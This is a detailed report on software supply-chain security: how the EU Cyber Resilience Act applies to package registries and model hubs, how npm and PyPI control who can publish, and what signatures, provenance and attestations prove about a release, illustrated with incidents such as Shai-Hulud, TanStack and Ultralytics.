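The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is binding. It covers software and hardware whose intended or foreseeable use includes a connection to a device or network. A duty generally arises when someone supplies such a product on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it.

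The Cyber Resilience Act places the heaviest duties on manufacturers, who develop a product or have it developed and market it under their own name. Distributors pass a product on without affecting its properties. Manufacturers who neglect their duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*.

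Where does that leave a registry? The answer is in the European Union's *Recital 20*. Merely hosting products on open repositories, including through package managers, does not in itself amount to making them available on the market. The host becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity. A recital helps with reading the articles but doesn't create a rule by itself, so a dispute would come back to what counts as commercial activity. (ENISA's advisory describes a package repository as a distributor, but only in the everyday sense.)

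Platforms had lobbied for this kind of distinction. In its *Position Paper Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), GitHub accepted that the distributor role could sensibly cover app stores and other channels for finished products, but warned that the draft might also cover platforms that support development, such as code hosts. GitHub had an interest in the outcome because it runs both a code host and npm. The distinction is still real, since app stores sell finished products to consumers, while npm mostly provides components to developers.

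The Act also creates a lighter role, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports the development of specific open source products intended for commercial activities and ensures their viability. Certain foundations are the typical case. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) sets out what a steward must do:

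- Write and document a cybersecurity policy that fosters secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities.
- Cooperate with market surveillance authorities, and show them the policy if they make a reasoned request.
- Report actively exploited vulnerabilities, as far as it is involved in developing the product.
- Report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development and that have an impact on the product's security.

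A steward may not put the CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity, on the software it supports. It faces no administrative fines, according to the IT company noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, so it risks much less than a manufacturer does if it ignores the policy requirement.

The Act has been in force since December 2024, but it applies in stages. According to DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the rules on bodies that assess conformity apply from 11 June 2026, the reporting duties from 11 September 2026 and the rest of the main requirements from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer who learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw must therefore already send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) adds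 that the reporting duties cover products already on the market.

The date when stewards must start reporting is less clear. Their reporting duty is in Article 24, but the reporting article that took effect early is Article 14, whose title refers to manufacturers. On a literal reading, stewards could wait until December 2027, though a cautious steward would prepare to report now.

On 27 July 2026, the European Commission adopted guidance on interpreting the Cyber Resilience Act. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to consult it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the part on open source. A person who charges a price for open source software places it on the market and becomes its manufacturer. Offering the software free of charge can also count as placing it on the market if the publisher uses it to monetise other products or services, or demands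 personal data for reasons other than security, compatibility or interoperability. A donation link or an offer of optional paid support doesn't count by itself.

An organisation that offers free and paid versions of its software has a steward's duties for the free version. The Act does not cover an individual who offers a free version, so Ines has no duties under it for tidewise.

### Three cases

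Stowage, the invented non-profit registry, charges nobody for the packages it hosts, and under Recital 20 it is not a distributor. It is probably not a steward for those packages either, though this is less clear. Recital 19 counts hosting software as a form of sustained support, and BCLP repeats this in its description of stewards. But a steward must also support specific products and ensure their viability, and Stowage accepts whatever people upload. If a regulator decided that Stowage was a steward, it would need a written policy and might have to report a serious break-in at its own servers.

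Next, suppose Stowage also ships the client program that developers use to install packages. The client runs on users' machines and connects to a network, so it is the kind of product the Act covers. It is open source and Stowage earns nothing from it, so Stowage has not placed it on the market and is not its manufacturer. The steward role fits the client much better than it fit the hosted packages, because Stowage maintains this specific program and keeps it viable. To qualify, the client must also be intended for commercial activities, which seems likely if companies build their products with it.

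The position changes if a company owns Stowage and sells private package hosting through the same client. On the Commission's interpretation, the company could then be the client's manufacturer, because it uses free software to monetise a service. The company's servers may also come into scope. The Act defines a product to include its remote data processing, meaning processing at a distance that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A package client can do little without its registry, so the Act could cover the registry as part of the client even if it doesn't cover the registry as a host.

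The company could argue that its servers are excluded. According to Orrick, the Commission excludes systems for a manufacturer's own operations, including the infrastructure for distributing security updates. That argument looks weak here, because the client's main purpose is to fetch other people's packages. Even if it failed, the company would be responsible for its own server software, not for every package on the server.

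The last case is a company that hosts other people's models for free and sells storage, computing power and a few other services. Which rules apply has to be decided separately for each part of its business.

| Activity | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Free public hosting of others' models | Outside, under Recital 20 |
| Running a model on its own servers for customers | Usually outside, as a remote service |
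| Selling downloadable models that others made | Distributor |
| Selling such models under its own name | Manufacturer |
| Shipping a free client library that brings in paying customers | Possibly manufacturer |

A regulator could challenge the first row by arguing that the free pages attract customers and that commercial supply includes supply free of charge. Recital 20 is probably better read as protecting the free pages, because otherwise it would do little for any commercial platform. The third row would be the most disruptive, because a distributor has to check that a product carries the CE marking before passing it on. A hub with millions of uploads could do that only for a small catalogue it had selected itself.

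All of this assumes that a model is software, which the European Union defines as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". A repository with Python files clearly contains code, and a pickle file can. It is doubtful whether a file that holds only numbers counts as code, so models in this safer format may be harder to bring under the Act. A program that includes such a model would still be in scope.

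Under the Act, software is open source only if its source is openly shared and people have the right to use, modify and redistribute it freely. Many models have public weights but restrictive licences, so a company that publishes one may not get the relief that the Act gives to unpaid open source. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue further guidance on how the Act interacts with the EU's AI Act.

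### Who should carry the burden

Critics complain that official guidance burdens users and leaves platforms alone, and that description is largely accurate. The table groups the documents by intended audience.

| Document | Addressee | Main demand | Force | Reach over a registry or hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA's package manager advisory | Developers who install packages | Select, pin, monitor and patch dependencies | Advice | None |
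| CISA's open source guide | US federal agencies | Assess projects; treat opaque AI models more strictly | Advice | None directly |
| Joint AI supply chain guidance | Organisations that develop or deploy AI | Use safe formats; verify and test models | Advice | As a vendor answering a customer's questions |
| CISA and G7 list for AI systems | Public and private organisations | Record an AI system's components | Advice | None directly |
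| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | AI developers and system operators | Secure the supply chain; publish hashes | Voluntary | Only for models it develops or runs |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Producers and acquirers of AI | Sign or hash models; verify them before reuse | Voluntary | Only for models it produces or acquires |
| OSPS Baseline | Open source projects | Document and secure the project | Voluntary | Only for its own open source code |
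| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, distributors, stewards and others | Secure products; report exploited flaws | Law | Client programs, paid catalogues, possibly stewardship |

Agencies have decent reasons to address users. Only a developer can decide whether a project needs another dependency, and only the developer's employer knows how much harm a failure would do. Agencies also write for the people they can influence. CISA can advise federal agencies on what they install, but a guide for them is an odd place to set rules for a registry that serves the whole world.

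Registries' limited capacity is another reason. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* lists the jobs of running a registry, from managing publishers' identities to validating packages, and reports that no registry does all of them in depth. If lawmakers added duties without funding, a small non-profit registry might restrict uploads or shut down, and users who went back to copying code from random websites would be no safer.

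Among registry users, the Cyber Resilience Act places the burden on companies that sell products. Orrick explains that a manufacturer isn't responsible for the compliance of each open source component it builds in, but must do due diligence on all of them. That seems fair, since the manufacturer earns money from the product and the package's author often earns nothing. It may also help registries, because a manufacturer that has to investigate hundreds of components has a reason to prefer a registry that publishes provenance, and perhaps to pay for one.

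These reasons work well for choosing and updating dependencies, but less well for the platform's own weaknesses. Tom can't stop Stowage's staff from handing Ines's account to a persuasive caller, or a hub from giving her old username to a stranger. He can pin a version, but that may not protect him. The joint guidance has the same problem. In it, the agencies report that platforms miss malicious models, then advise each organisation to evaluate scanners for itself. Thousands of organisations would have to repeat work that a hub could do once, and most of them would do it worse.

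The capacity argument also supports lighter duties only for some platforms, such as a registry with three staff. It is a poor reason to exempt GitHub's npm or a hub with paying customers. Lawmakers could scale the duties to a platform's revenue or number of downloads, starting with account recovery and the reuse of names, where users can do least to protect themselves. For now, of the documents covered here, only the Principles recommend such measures to registries directly, and a registry can ignore them without penalty.

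## Controlling who can publish a package

To publish a bad version of tidewise, an attacker can log in as Ines, use a token that publishes on her behalf, or take over the workflow that builds her releases. No law requires npm or PyPI to guard against these attacks, but both have tightened their rules considerably since 2022. npm made its biggest changes only after attackers had shown that the old rules could stop little.

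### One-time codes and security keys

When Ines sets up MFA with a phone app, the app and the registry store the same secret. At login, each computes a six-digit code from the secret and the current time, and the registry lets her in if the codes match. The calculation doesn't involve the website's address, so a code that Ines types into a fake npm page also works on the real one. The attacker's server usually has about 30 seconds to pass it on. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes an npm phishing page that afterwards sends its victims to the real sign-in page, so they assume the login failed.

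When Ines registers a security key, the device creates a cryptographic key pair for npm's website and gives npm only the public half. At each login, npm sends a random challenge, which the browser passes to the device along with the address of the page she is on. The device signs both. It has no key pair for a look-alike site's address, and npm would reject a signature that included the wrong address, so even if the site fools Ines, the attacker has no valid signature to relay. She loses this protection if she keeps an authenticator app as a backup, because the fake page can ask for a code instead.

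In September 2025, Josh Junon, who maintained chalk and debug, two small utilities that many JavaScript projects depend on, received a phishing email about multi-factor authentication (MFA). The email led to a fake page where Junon entered both the login and a one-time code, according to The Hacker News. The attackers then put malware into 18 of Junon's packages, as SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports. Junon was using MFA, as registries had been asking maintainers to do for years, but it didn't stop the attack.

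PyPI has required MFA from all its users since 1 January 2024, although accounts unused since then may still lack it. npm's mandate depends on a package's popularity. In February 2022, npm began with the maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents. That November, it extended the rule to packages with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents. Since December 2025, npm has also enabled MFA for publishing by default in new packages, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Existing packages keep their old settings.

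Neither mandate requires a security key. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) told maintainers to use WebAuthn or passkeys for new setups, but only to consider switching if they already used app codes. Socket, which sells supply chain security tools, reports that npm then blocked new setups with app codes. GitHub plans to retire the codes altogether. Until it does, the trick that worked on Junon could still work on a maintainer who set up app codes before autumn 2025 and never switched.

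Even a security key can't protect an account once malware is on the maintainer's computer, because the malware can copy the session after login. Adventures in Nodeland, a Node.js maintainer's blog, describes an attempt to get such malware installed. A polite, rather urgent contact wanted the author to install "review software" from a direct download link and kept following up. The same people approached the maintainers of Lodash, dotenv and several other very popular packages.

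### Getting back into an account

Registries have to let people back in when they forget a password, and attackers can use the same process. If a package maintainer lets their email domain lapse, a stranger who buys it can receive the maintainer's password resets, and the reset looks normal to PyPI. According to TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks*, someone used this method in 2022 to take over ctx, a Python package, and deliver malware through it.

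MFA helps here too, because the stranger would need the second factor as well as the new password, or would have to convince PyPI's staff to approve a full account recovery. An old account that never had MFA lacks this protection.

PyPI now checks whether the domains in its users' email addresses have begun to expire, and stops treating an address as verified if its domain has. *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) reports that more than 1,800 addresses had lost their verified status since early June 2025. This figure is useful because the CISA and OpenSSF levels place the check at level 2, and reviewers of the draft doubted that it would work reliably. PyPI admits that the check isn't perfect. It is unlikely to catch a domain that the owner has sold, because it looks for expiry, and it can't help if someone breaks into the mailbox itself.

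npm has added a delay for its most important accounts. Since June 2026, if someone changes the email address on a high-impact account or uses a recovery code, npm makes the account read-only for 72 hours, GitHub explains. The real owner has three days to notice and object. It is a simple idea and probably a good one, since the attacks covered here depend on speed. It does nothing for less popular accounts or for a maintainer who is away for a long weekend.

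### Tokens that outlive their purpose

An API token lets a program publish with nobody present, so MFA at login doesn't stop someone from publishing with a stolen one. npm's classic tokens, its oldest kind, could last indefinitely and often gave access to every package their owner maintained. People left these tokens in configuration files and build services, where malware could find them.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that GitHub learned of on 14 September 2025, spread by stealing maintainers' npm tokens. The attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to add an install script to popular packages. The script searched each machine it reached for npm tokens and other secrets. With a maintainer's token, the worm could publish infected versions of that person's packages, which then infected more machines. GitHub reported removing more than 500 packages, but SecurityWeek counts 195 packages and more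 than 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure may be a count of versions.

GitHub responded with a plan to allow only three ways of publishing: by hand with MFA, with a token that lasts seven days, or through trusted publishing. After feedback from maintainers, it soon relaxed the token limit, making seven days the default and 90 days the maximum, Socket reports.

npm stopped issuing classic tokens on 5 November 2025. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) gave maintainers until 19 November to replace their existing ones, but npm did not revoke them until 9 December. Newer tokens with distant expiry dates had those dates moved up to 3 February 2026. A maintainer who logs in from the command line now gets a two-hour session instead of a lasting token, and must use MFA to publish during it.

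A CI workflow can't tap a security key, however, so GitHub let maintainers create 90-day tokens that bypass MFA. Adam La Morre of Chainguard, a company that sells packages rebuilt from source, complained in The Hacker News that these are extremely similar to classic tokens. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the new tokens expire and a maintainer can limit them to particular packages. But a token's remaining lifetime would have made little difference against the Shai-Hulud worm, which could do its damage within minutes of finding one.

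Until July 2026, a thief could use a stolen MFA-bypass token to publish npm packages, create further tokens or add a new maintainer. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that the new tokens or maintainer let the thief keep access after the victim revoked the original token. Creating tokens and adding maintainers now require a person to authenticate with a second factor. GitHub also plans to stop MFA-bypass tokens from publishing directly, with a target date of January 2027. After that, a workflow could use one only to read private packages or to submit a release for a maintainer's approval.

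Stolen tokens also led to malicious releases on PyPI in March 2026. Akamai (2026) traces the thefts to a badly configured workflow in the GitHub repository of Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. The attackers stole a GitHub access token from that workflow, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the compromise of Trivy then exposed an API token for PyPI. According to Datadog Security Labs, the attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, on 24 March and of Telnyx, a telephony library, on 27 March. Both releases collected credentials from the machines that installed them, which the attackers could have used for further thefts.

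Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads of the two compromised LiteLLM versions in 46 minutes. Many of these were probably automated builds. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which did not pin its version in a way that would have excluded the compromised releases.

Shorter token lifetimes might have helped at the start. The attackers stole Trivy's GitHub token three weeks before they used it, so a seven-day limit could have stopped the attack at that step. A registry can also revoke tokens as soon as it learns of a theft. After a different group of attackers copied tokens out of GitHub workflows, PyPI invalidated all the affected ones and found no sign that anyone had used them on PyPI. But revocation depends on somebody noticing the theft before the thief publishes, and it is safer to have no stored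 token at all.

### Trusted publishing, step by step

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. To use it for tidewise, Ines opens the package's settings on npm and enters her GitHub user name, repository name and workflow filename, such as publish.yml. From then on, each release goes through the same exchange.

1. **Workflow identity token.** The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token, which it can do only if Ines has given it that permission. GitHub signs the token, which names the repository, the workflow file and the branch it ran from.
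2. **Registry check.** The npm client sends the token to the registry. npm checks GitHub's signature and compares the repository and filename with what Ines entered.
3. **Short-lived credential.** If they match, npm returns a credential for publishing tidewise. It expires within minutes.
4. **Upload.** The client uses the credential to upload the release. npm usually also attaches an attestation that records where the workflow built it.

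Ines no longer has a publishing token in her build service, so she doesn't have to replace one every few months, and malware that searches the service for saved secrets won't find one. This would have prevented a theft like LiteLLM's, and Telnyx adopted trusted publishing after the attack.

Trusted publishing lets a named workflow publish releases, but npm still accepts releases published with tokens or by hand, according to its documentation. npm strongly recommends that maintainers then choose a setting that requires MFA and disallows tokens. A maintainer who sets up trusted publishing but leaves a working token on her laptop gains some convenience but hardly any security, because anyone who steals the token could still use it to publish.

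The strictest setting still lets a logged-in maintainer publish by hand, as shown by the takeover of axios, a widely used library for web requests. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions. One of them, 0.30.4, belonged to an older line of the library. npm's records listed the same account for it as for the genuine version 0.30.3, so users could not tell from the account name that it was malicious.

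*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI. The attacker held only a publishing token in six of them and controlled the maintainer's account in the other six. The sample is small, comes from public write-ups, and leaves out attacks through a project's own workflow, which have since become a serious problem. Still, it suggests that a registry can't rely on better tokens alone.

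### When the attacker controls the workflow

npm's documentation promises that the tokens used in trusted publishing "cannot be extracted or reused". In May 2026, attackers extracted one from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* notes that the project had MFA on every maintainer's account, used trusted publishing and attached signed attestations to all its releases.

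The attackers pushed a commit to a fork, a copy of TanStack's repository that outsiders can create. They placed malicious code in the project's build cache, which stores files that workflows reuse to save time. When the real release workflow later loaded the cache, it ran their code. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the code read the identity token from the build machine's memory and published 84 malicious packages directly to npm. The workflow's conditions for publishing did not stop the attackers, because they never used its publishing step. As far as npm could tell, the request came from the right workflow in the right repository.

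On 1 June 2026, attackers published more than 30 Red Hat packages containing a worm that stole credentials. They had compromised a maintainer's GitHub account and used it to create short-lived branches, each with a counterfeit release workflow, according to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. Red Hat's protections on its main branch didn't stop the attack because the attackers never changed that branch.

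By default, npm checks the name of the workflow file but doesn't require a particular branch, even though GitHub's identity token includes the branch the workflow ran from. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* points out that anyone who can push a branch can create a workflow file with the required name. A project can close this gap with npm's optional environment field. On GitHub, an environment is a named set of rules for a job, and the project can limit it to the main branch or require a person to approve each run.

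GitHub has since made some of these attacks harder. In June 2026, it stopped less trusted workflows from changing the shared cache, and changed its standard checkout tool to stop fetching an outsider's code in the most commonly exploited situations. The sample release workflow in npm's documentation now turns off caching too. These fixes are sensible, but each addresses a technique attackers already know. An attacker who finds another way to run code inside the release workflow can still request a valid identity token.

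### Holding a release for approval

Staged publishing addresses this more generally by requiring a maintainer to approve a package before anyone can install it. It became generally available on 22 May 2026, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). The workflow uploads the finished package to a queue, and a maintainer approves it with a second factor, on the website or from the command line. The workflow's identity token can't be used for approval, so an attacker who has stolen only that token can't release the package unless a maintainer approves it.

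If TanStack had limited its workflow to staging, the attackers could have filled the queue with malicious packages, but users would probably have been safe. The maintainers would have been suspicious of releases they hadn't started awaiting their approval.

A maintainer can still approve a bad release. Approval proves that someone with a second factor was present, but it is little evidence that they read the code. If an attacker tampers with a release that the maintainer started, the maintainer will expect to see it in the queue and may approve it out of habit. npm reduces this risk slightly by disabling the approval button until its malware scan has finished (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). An attacker who has taken over both the maintainer's account and second factor can approve their own release.

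npm let trusted publishing configurations created before 20 May 2026 keep publishing directly so that existing workflows wouldn't break. Since 3 September, new configurations can only stage releases by default, though the maintainer can also allow direct publishing. A package can have up to ten configurations, and a release needs to match only one, so an attacker can target one that allows direct publishing even if the other nine can only stage releases.

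For workflows that can't use trusted publishing yet, GitHub offers a token that can submit a release but not publish it (*Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation*, 2026). The token can still move a dist-tag, a label such as "latest" that clients use to choose which version to fetch, so a thief could point "latest" back at an old version with a known flaw.

Trusted publishing didn't cover dist-tags at first, so some maintainers kept a long-lived token only to move them. On 30 September 2026, GitHub removed that need by letting maintainers give trusted publishing permission to move dist-tags (*Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing*, 2026). The permission is off by default, which is sensible because an attacker could misuse it.

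### SlugFest and the reuse of repository names

npm's check of the repository had a further weakness, which the security company Bloom Security named SlugFest. A slug is the combination of an owner and a repository, such as inesk/tidewise. npm stored this name when a maintainer set up trusted publishing, but names on GitHub can change hands.

Suppose Ines sets up trusted publishing from inesk/tidewise but keeps releasing by hand. A year later, she renames her GitHub account, which frees the name inesk. A stranger registers it, creates a repository called tidewise and adds a workflow named publish.yml. GitHub correctly signs an identity token for inesk/tidewise, npm finds a match, and the stranger can publish new versions of her package without stealing anything.

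GitHub gives every owner and repository a permanent numeric ID, and its identity tokens already contained both IDs, but npm didn't check them. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 packages open to this attack, with over a million combined downloads a month. Bloom tested the attack on its own package. Nobody knows whether criminals had used it before.

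Accounts of the flaw differ on which packages were at risk. Help Net Security describes it as affecting maintainers who had renamed, moved or deleted a repository. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that a package was at risk only if the repository had never published a version of it to npm, because the first successful release tied the configuration to the permanent ID.

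GitHub also retires a repository's name, so that nobody else can take it, if the repository had more than 100 clones in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account. Bloom says its count already excludes such cases.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. The fix came on 2 October. Almost four months is slow, especially because GitHub already understood the problem. In April, GitHub (2026) had announced that it would add permanent IDs to the part of the identity token that cloud providers check, citing the reuse of old names. But npm, which GitHub owns, still relied on the name alone when Bloom reported the flaw.

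A new configuration now expires unless it successfully publishes a release within 48 hours. Once it does, npm ties it to the repository's permanent identity. This prevents a stranger who takes over an abandoned repository name months later from publishing, but not one who takes it over in the first two days. GitHub's statement doesn't make clear whether older configurations were also tied to a permanent identity. Maintainers who have moved or renamed a repository should list their configurations and replace any that point to the old name.

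The 48-hour rule does not protect against an attack on the genuine repository, such as the one on TanStack. The other controls have similar limits, so a popular package needs several of them.

| Control | Stops | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| App codes | Logins with a leaked password | Fake pages that relay the code |
| Security keys | Fake login pages | Malware on the maintainer's computer; weaker backup methods |
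| Checks for expired email domains | Password resets through a domain that a stranger has bought after it lapsed | Theft of the mailbox itself |
| 72-hour account lock | Publishing straight after a hijacked recovery | Less popular accounts; owners who don't notice in time |
| Short-lived tokens | Use of old, forgotten tokens | Thieves who publish at once |
| Trusted publishing, with tokens disallowed | Theft of stored publishing tokens | Compromised workflows; stolen accounts |
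| Staged publishing | Direct releases by a compromised workflow | Stolen accounts with the second factor; careless approval |
| 48-hour expiry of unused configurations | Later reuse of an abandoned repository name | Attacks on the genuine repository |

### Should a registry compel its maintainers?

GitHub first planned to let adoption of trusted publishing grow on its own, but after Shai-Hulud it decided that attackers wouldn't wait. Most PyPI uploads in 2025 still didn't use trusted publishing, which supports GitHub's view. And if Ines declines a control, Tom and everyone else who installs tidewise bear most of the risk.

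Some maintainer groups have warned against treating trusted publishing as an upgrade for everyone, especially for critical packages, according to an article that readers debated in feross's thread, *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens*. They objected that it worked with few build services, couldn't handle the first release of a new package and didn't require MFA at the moment of publishing. One of the designers of PyPI's version replied that the criticism wasn't strictly accurate, because they had built it to work with any suitable identity provider. PyPI also lets people set up trusted publishing before a project exists. The complaints were therefore mostly about npm's version, which npm could improve.

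npm has improved parts of trusted publishing. It added CircleCI as a third supported build service in April 2026, and staged publishing now provides the second authentication factor that was missing. But maintainers can still set up trusted publishing only in the settings of an existing package, so they have to publish the first release another way. Companies that run workflows on their own build machines can't use trusted publishing yet, although npm intends to support them.

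Adventures in Nodeland argues against relying on trusted publishing in the first place. The TanStack and Red Hat cases make that argument hard to dismiss. Trusted publishing shifts much of the risk from the registry account to the code host and the build service, and a maintainer who doesn't know how to secure a workflow may be no better off. But a project can combine a workflow that can only stage releases with a maintainer who approves them. An attacker would then have to compromise both, and this seems to be the best setup npm offers.

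It also takes more effort, because somebody has to be available to approve each release, and a project that publishes dozens of packages together may have a lot to approve. A volunteer with one small library may spend only a minute on this a few times a year. The cost of equipment, which worried a reviewer of the CISA and OpenSSF levels, is now a weaker objection because GitHub accepts passkeys, and most recent phones and laptops can store one without a separate security key. A maintainer who has an old phone and can't afford a new one still has a fair complaint, and a registry that imposes the requirement ought to help them.

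GitHub's plan for npm is a reasonable compromise. It doesn't plan to make trusted publishing compulsory, but from January 2027 it wants every automated release to either use trusted publishing or have a maintainer's approval. A company that publishes from its own build machines would then need a maintainer to approve every automated release, at least until npm supports trusted publishing from those machines.

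## Signatures and provenance for packages and models

Suppose an attacker gets past the publishing controls and releases a malicious version of tidewise. Tom can't see how well Ines protects her login or her workflow. He can check the evidence that comes with the release, mostly signatures, but he has to know what each one means.

### Three claims behind a signature

The weakest guarantee a signature can provide is that the registry served these bytes. npm signs each package version with the registry's key, so a client can detect whether a mirror has changed the file. But a release pushed with a stolen token is signed the same way as a genuine one, as Nesbitt explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026).

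PyPI's publish attestation records the stronger claim that a particular person or workflow uploaded the file. npm's provenance goes further by identifying the source and build that produced the file. The table shows what Tom would find after two kinds of attack.

| Claim | Example | Release published with a stolen token | Release from a hijacked workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registry served these bytes | npm's registry signature | Valid | Valid |
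| This workflow uploaded them | PyPI's publish attestation | Missing | Valid |
| This source and build produced them | npm's provenance | Missing, or names the attacker's repository | Valid |

### Why PyPI dropped PGP

PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, a system for signing and encrypting files. Maintainers kept the same private key for years and put the matching public key on a keyserver for others to find. A user could check that a certain key had signed a file, but still had to find out whether that key belonged to the maintainer.

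*Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports that most of the PGP keys used to sign PyPI packages could not be meaningfully verified. In three years, 1,069 keys had made about 50,000 signatures. Roughly 30% of the keys were missing from the major public keyservers, and nearly half of the rest had expired or lacked proper identity information, which left 36% that could be meaningfully verified. Even if those keys had made all the signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time. Since May 2023, PyPI has silently ignored uploaded PGP signatures.

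A participant in the discussion thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* objected that PyPI's administrators had hinted for years that the feature might be removed, which gave projects a reason not to use it. That may explain some of the low uptake, but not why the people who did sign so often used keys that nobody could check.

### Signing without a lasting key

Sigstore is an open source project, backed by OpenSSF, that replaces the maintainer's long-lived key with an identity she already has, such as a GitHub account or a workflow. When Ines's workflow releases tidewise, signing goes like this, according to Sigstore:

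1. A program on the build machine creates a key pair in memory.
2. It sends the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, along with an identity token from GitHub that names the workflow.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that workflow. The certificate soon expires.
4. The program signs the release with the private key and then destroys the key.
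5. It sends the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log. Rekor adds a timestamp, and nobody can later change the entry without detection.

To verify the release, Tom's client checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. It also checks that the certificate came from Sigstore and names the workflow Tom expects, and that Rekor has an entry for the signature. The certificate will have expired by the time Tom sees it, so the client needs the timestamp to confirm that the certificate was valid when the workflow used it.

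Ines has no private key to lose, and Tom doesn't have to find her public key. But both depend on the company that confirms her identity. LWN lists reliance on a handful of such providers among Sigstore's drawbacks. If somebody takes over Ines's GitHub account, Fulcio may issue them a valid certificate in her name.

If someone else signs a package using a maintainer's identity, the log will contain an entry the maintainer didn't expect. But Sigstore's *Security model* warns that Fulcio, its certificate authority, doesn't watch for misuse, so users have to monitor the log for their own identities. A company can automate this, but few volunteers who maintain one small library are likely to do it.

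### What npm and PyPI attach to a release

npm's provenance follows SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a set of industry guidelines for supply chain security. The record names the source repository, the commit and the build workflow. npm introduced it in April 2023 as an option for packages built from a public repository on GitHub's or GitLab's cloud machines. Trusted publishing from those services now includes it by default.

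Each such release has two signed statements. The SLSA provenance is signed with a Sigstore certificate, and npm's statement that it published the version is signed with the registry's key. With both, Tom can find the commit from which the workflow built tidewise and read the code there.

PyPI began accepting attestations in November 2024. It requires the body of its publish attestation to be empty, so all the information comes from the signature, which identifies the workflow that uploaded the file. That identity must match the project's trusted publisher. PyPI also accepts SLSA provenance, but its usual publishing tool doesn't produce it. Nesbitt found only a publish attestation for a recent release of pip, Python's package installer.

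The security company Trail of Bits did much of the development. Its *Attestations* (2024) describes enabling attestations by default as a key design constraint, and maintainers who use trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub tool get them automatically. Making this a priority was sensible after the experience with PGP.

Users still have to decide whose attestations to trust. PyPI's *Security model* gives the example of a project whose releases come from pypa/sampleproject until one comes from pypa/evil-sampleproject. The new attestation can be genuine and still be a warning sign. A client could record the first identity it sees for a project and warn the user if a later release has a different identity or no attestation.

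### What attestations revealed at Ultralytics

In December 2024, attackers put cryptocurrency-mining code into four releases of Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision. PyPI had launched attestations three weeks earlier, and the project was already using them.

The attackers poisoned Ultralytics' build cache, as others later did at TanStack, and the release workflow published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with valid attestations. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that 8.3.41 stayed up for about 12 hours and 8.3.42 for one. Two days later, the attackers used an old API token that the workflow could still read to publish 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 without attestations.

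This difference was very useful to investigators. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attestations and the public log showed that the first two releases had come through the project's workflow. The malicious code therefore had to have come from the source repository or entered during the build, and the investigators' search led them to the cache. For the later two releases, the missing attestations and the lack of repository activity pointed to a token.

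Attestations helped users much less. Anyone who checked the attestations on 8.3.41 before installing it would have found them valid, even though the package contained a mining program. Glenn Jocher, the chief executive of Ultralytics, said that the attack had apparently bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Socket reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits rejected this, citing the valid attestations on the compromised packages. Woodruff was right, since the attestations correctly named the workflow that published the files.

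A client could have caught versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 by noticing that the usual attestation was missing. In its analysis, PyPI looked forward to tools that would do this. Less than a year later, pnpm, an alternative to npm's client, began offering such a check for npm packages.

### Refusing releases with weaker evidence

pnpm's check is an optional setting called no-downgrade, introduced in November 2025. It ranks a release from a trusted publisher above one with provenance only, and ranks both above a release with neither. In pnpm 10, if any earlier version of a package had stronger evidence than the one Tom wants, the whole installation stops. Earlier means published earlier, whatever the version number, although a stable release doesn't have to match a prerelease.

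Santos-Grueiro measured how often this rule gets in the way and which attacks it could catch. The study also compared the evidence that five registries publish, using four samples totaling 1,181 packages, with releases from April 2024 to September 2026.

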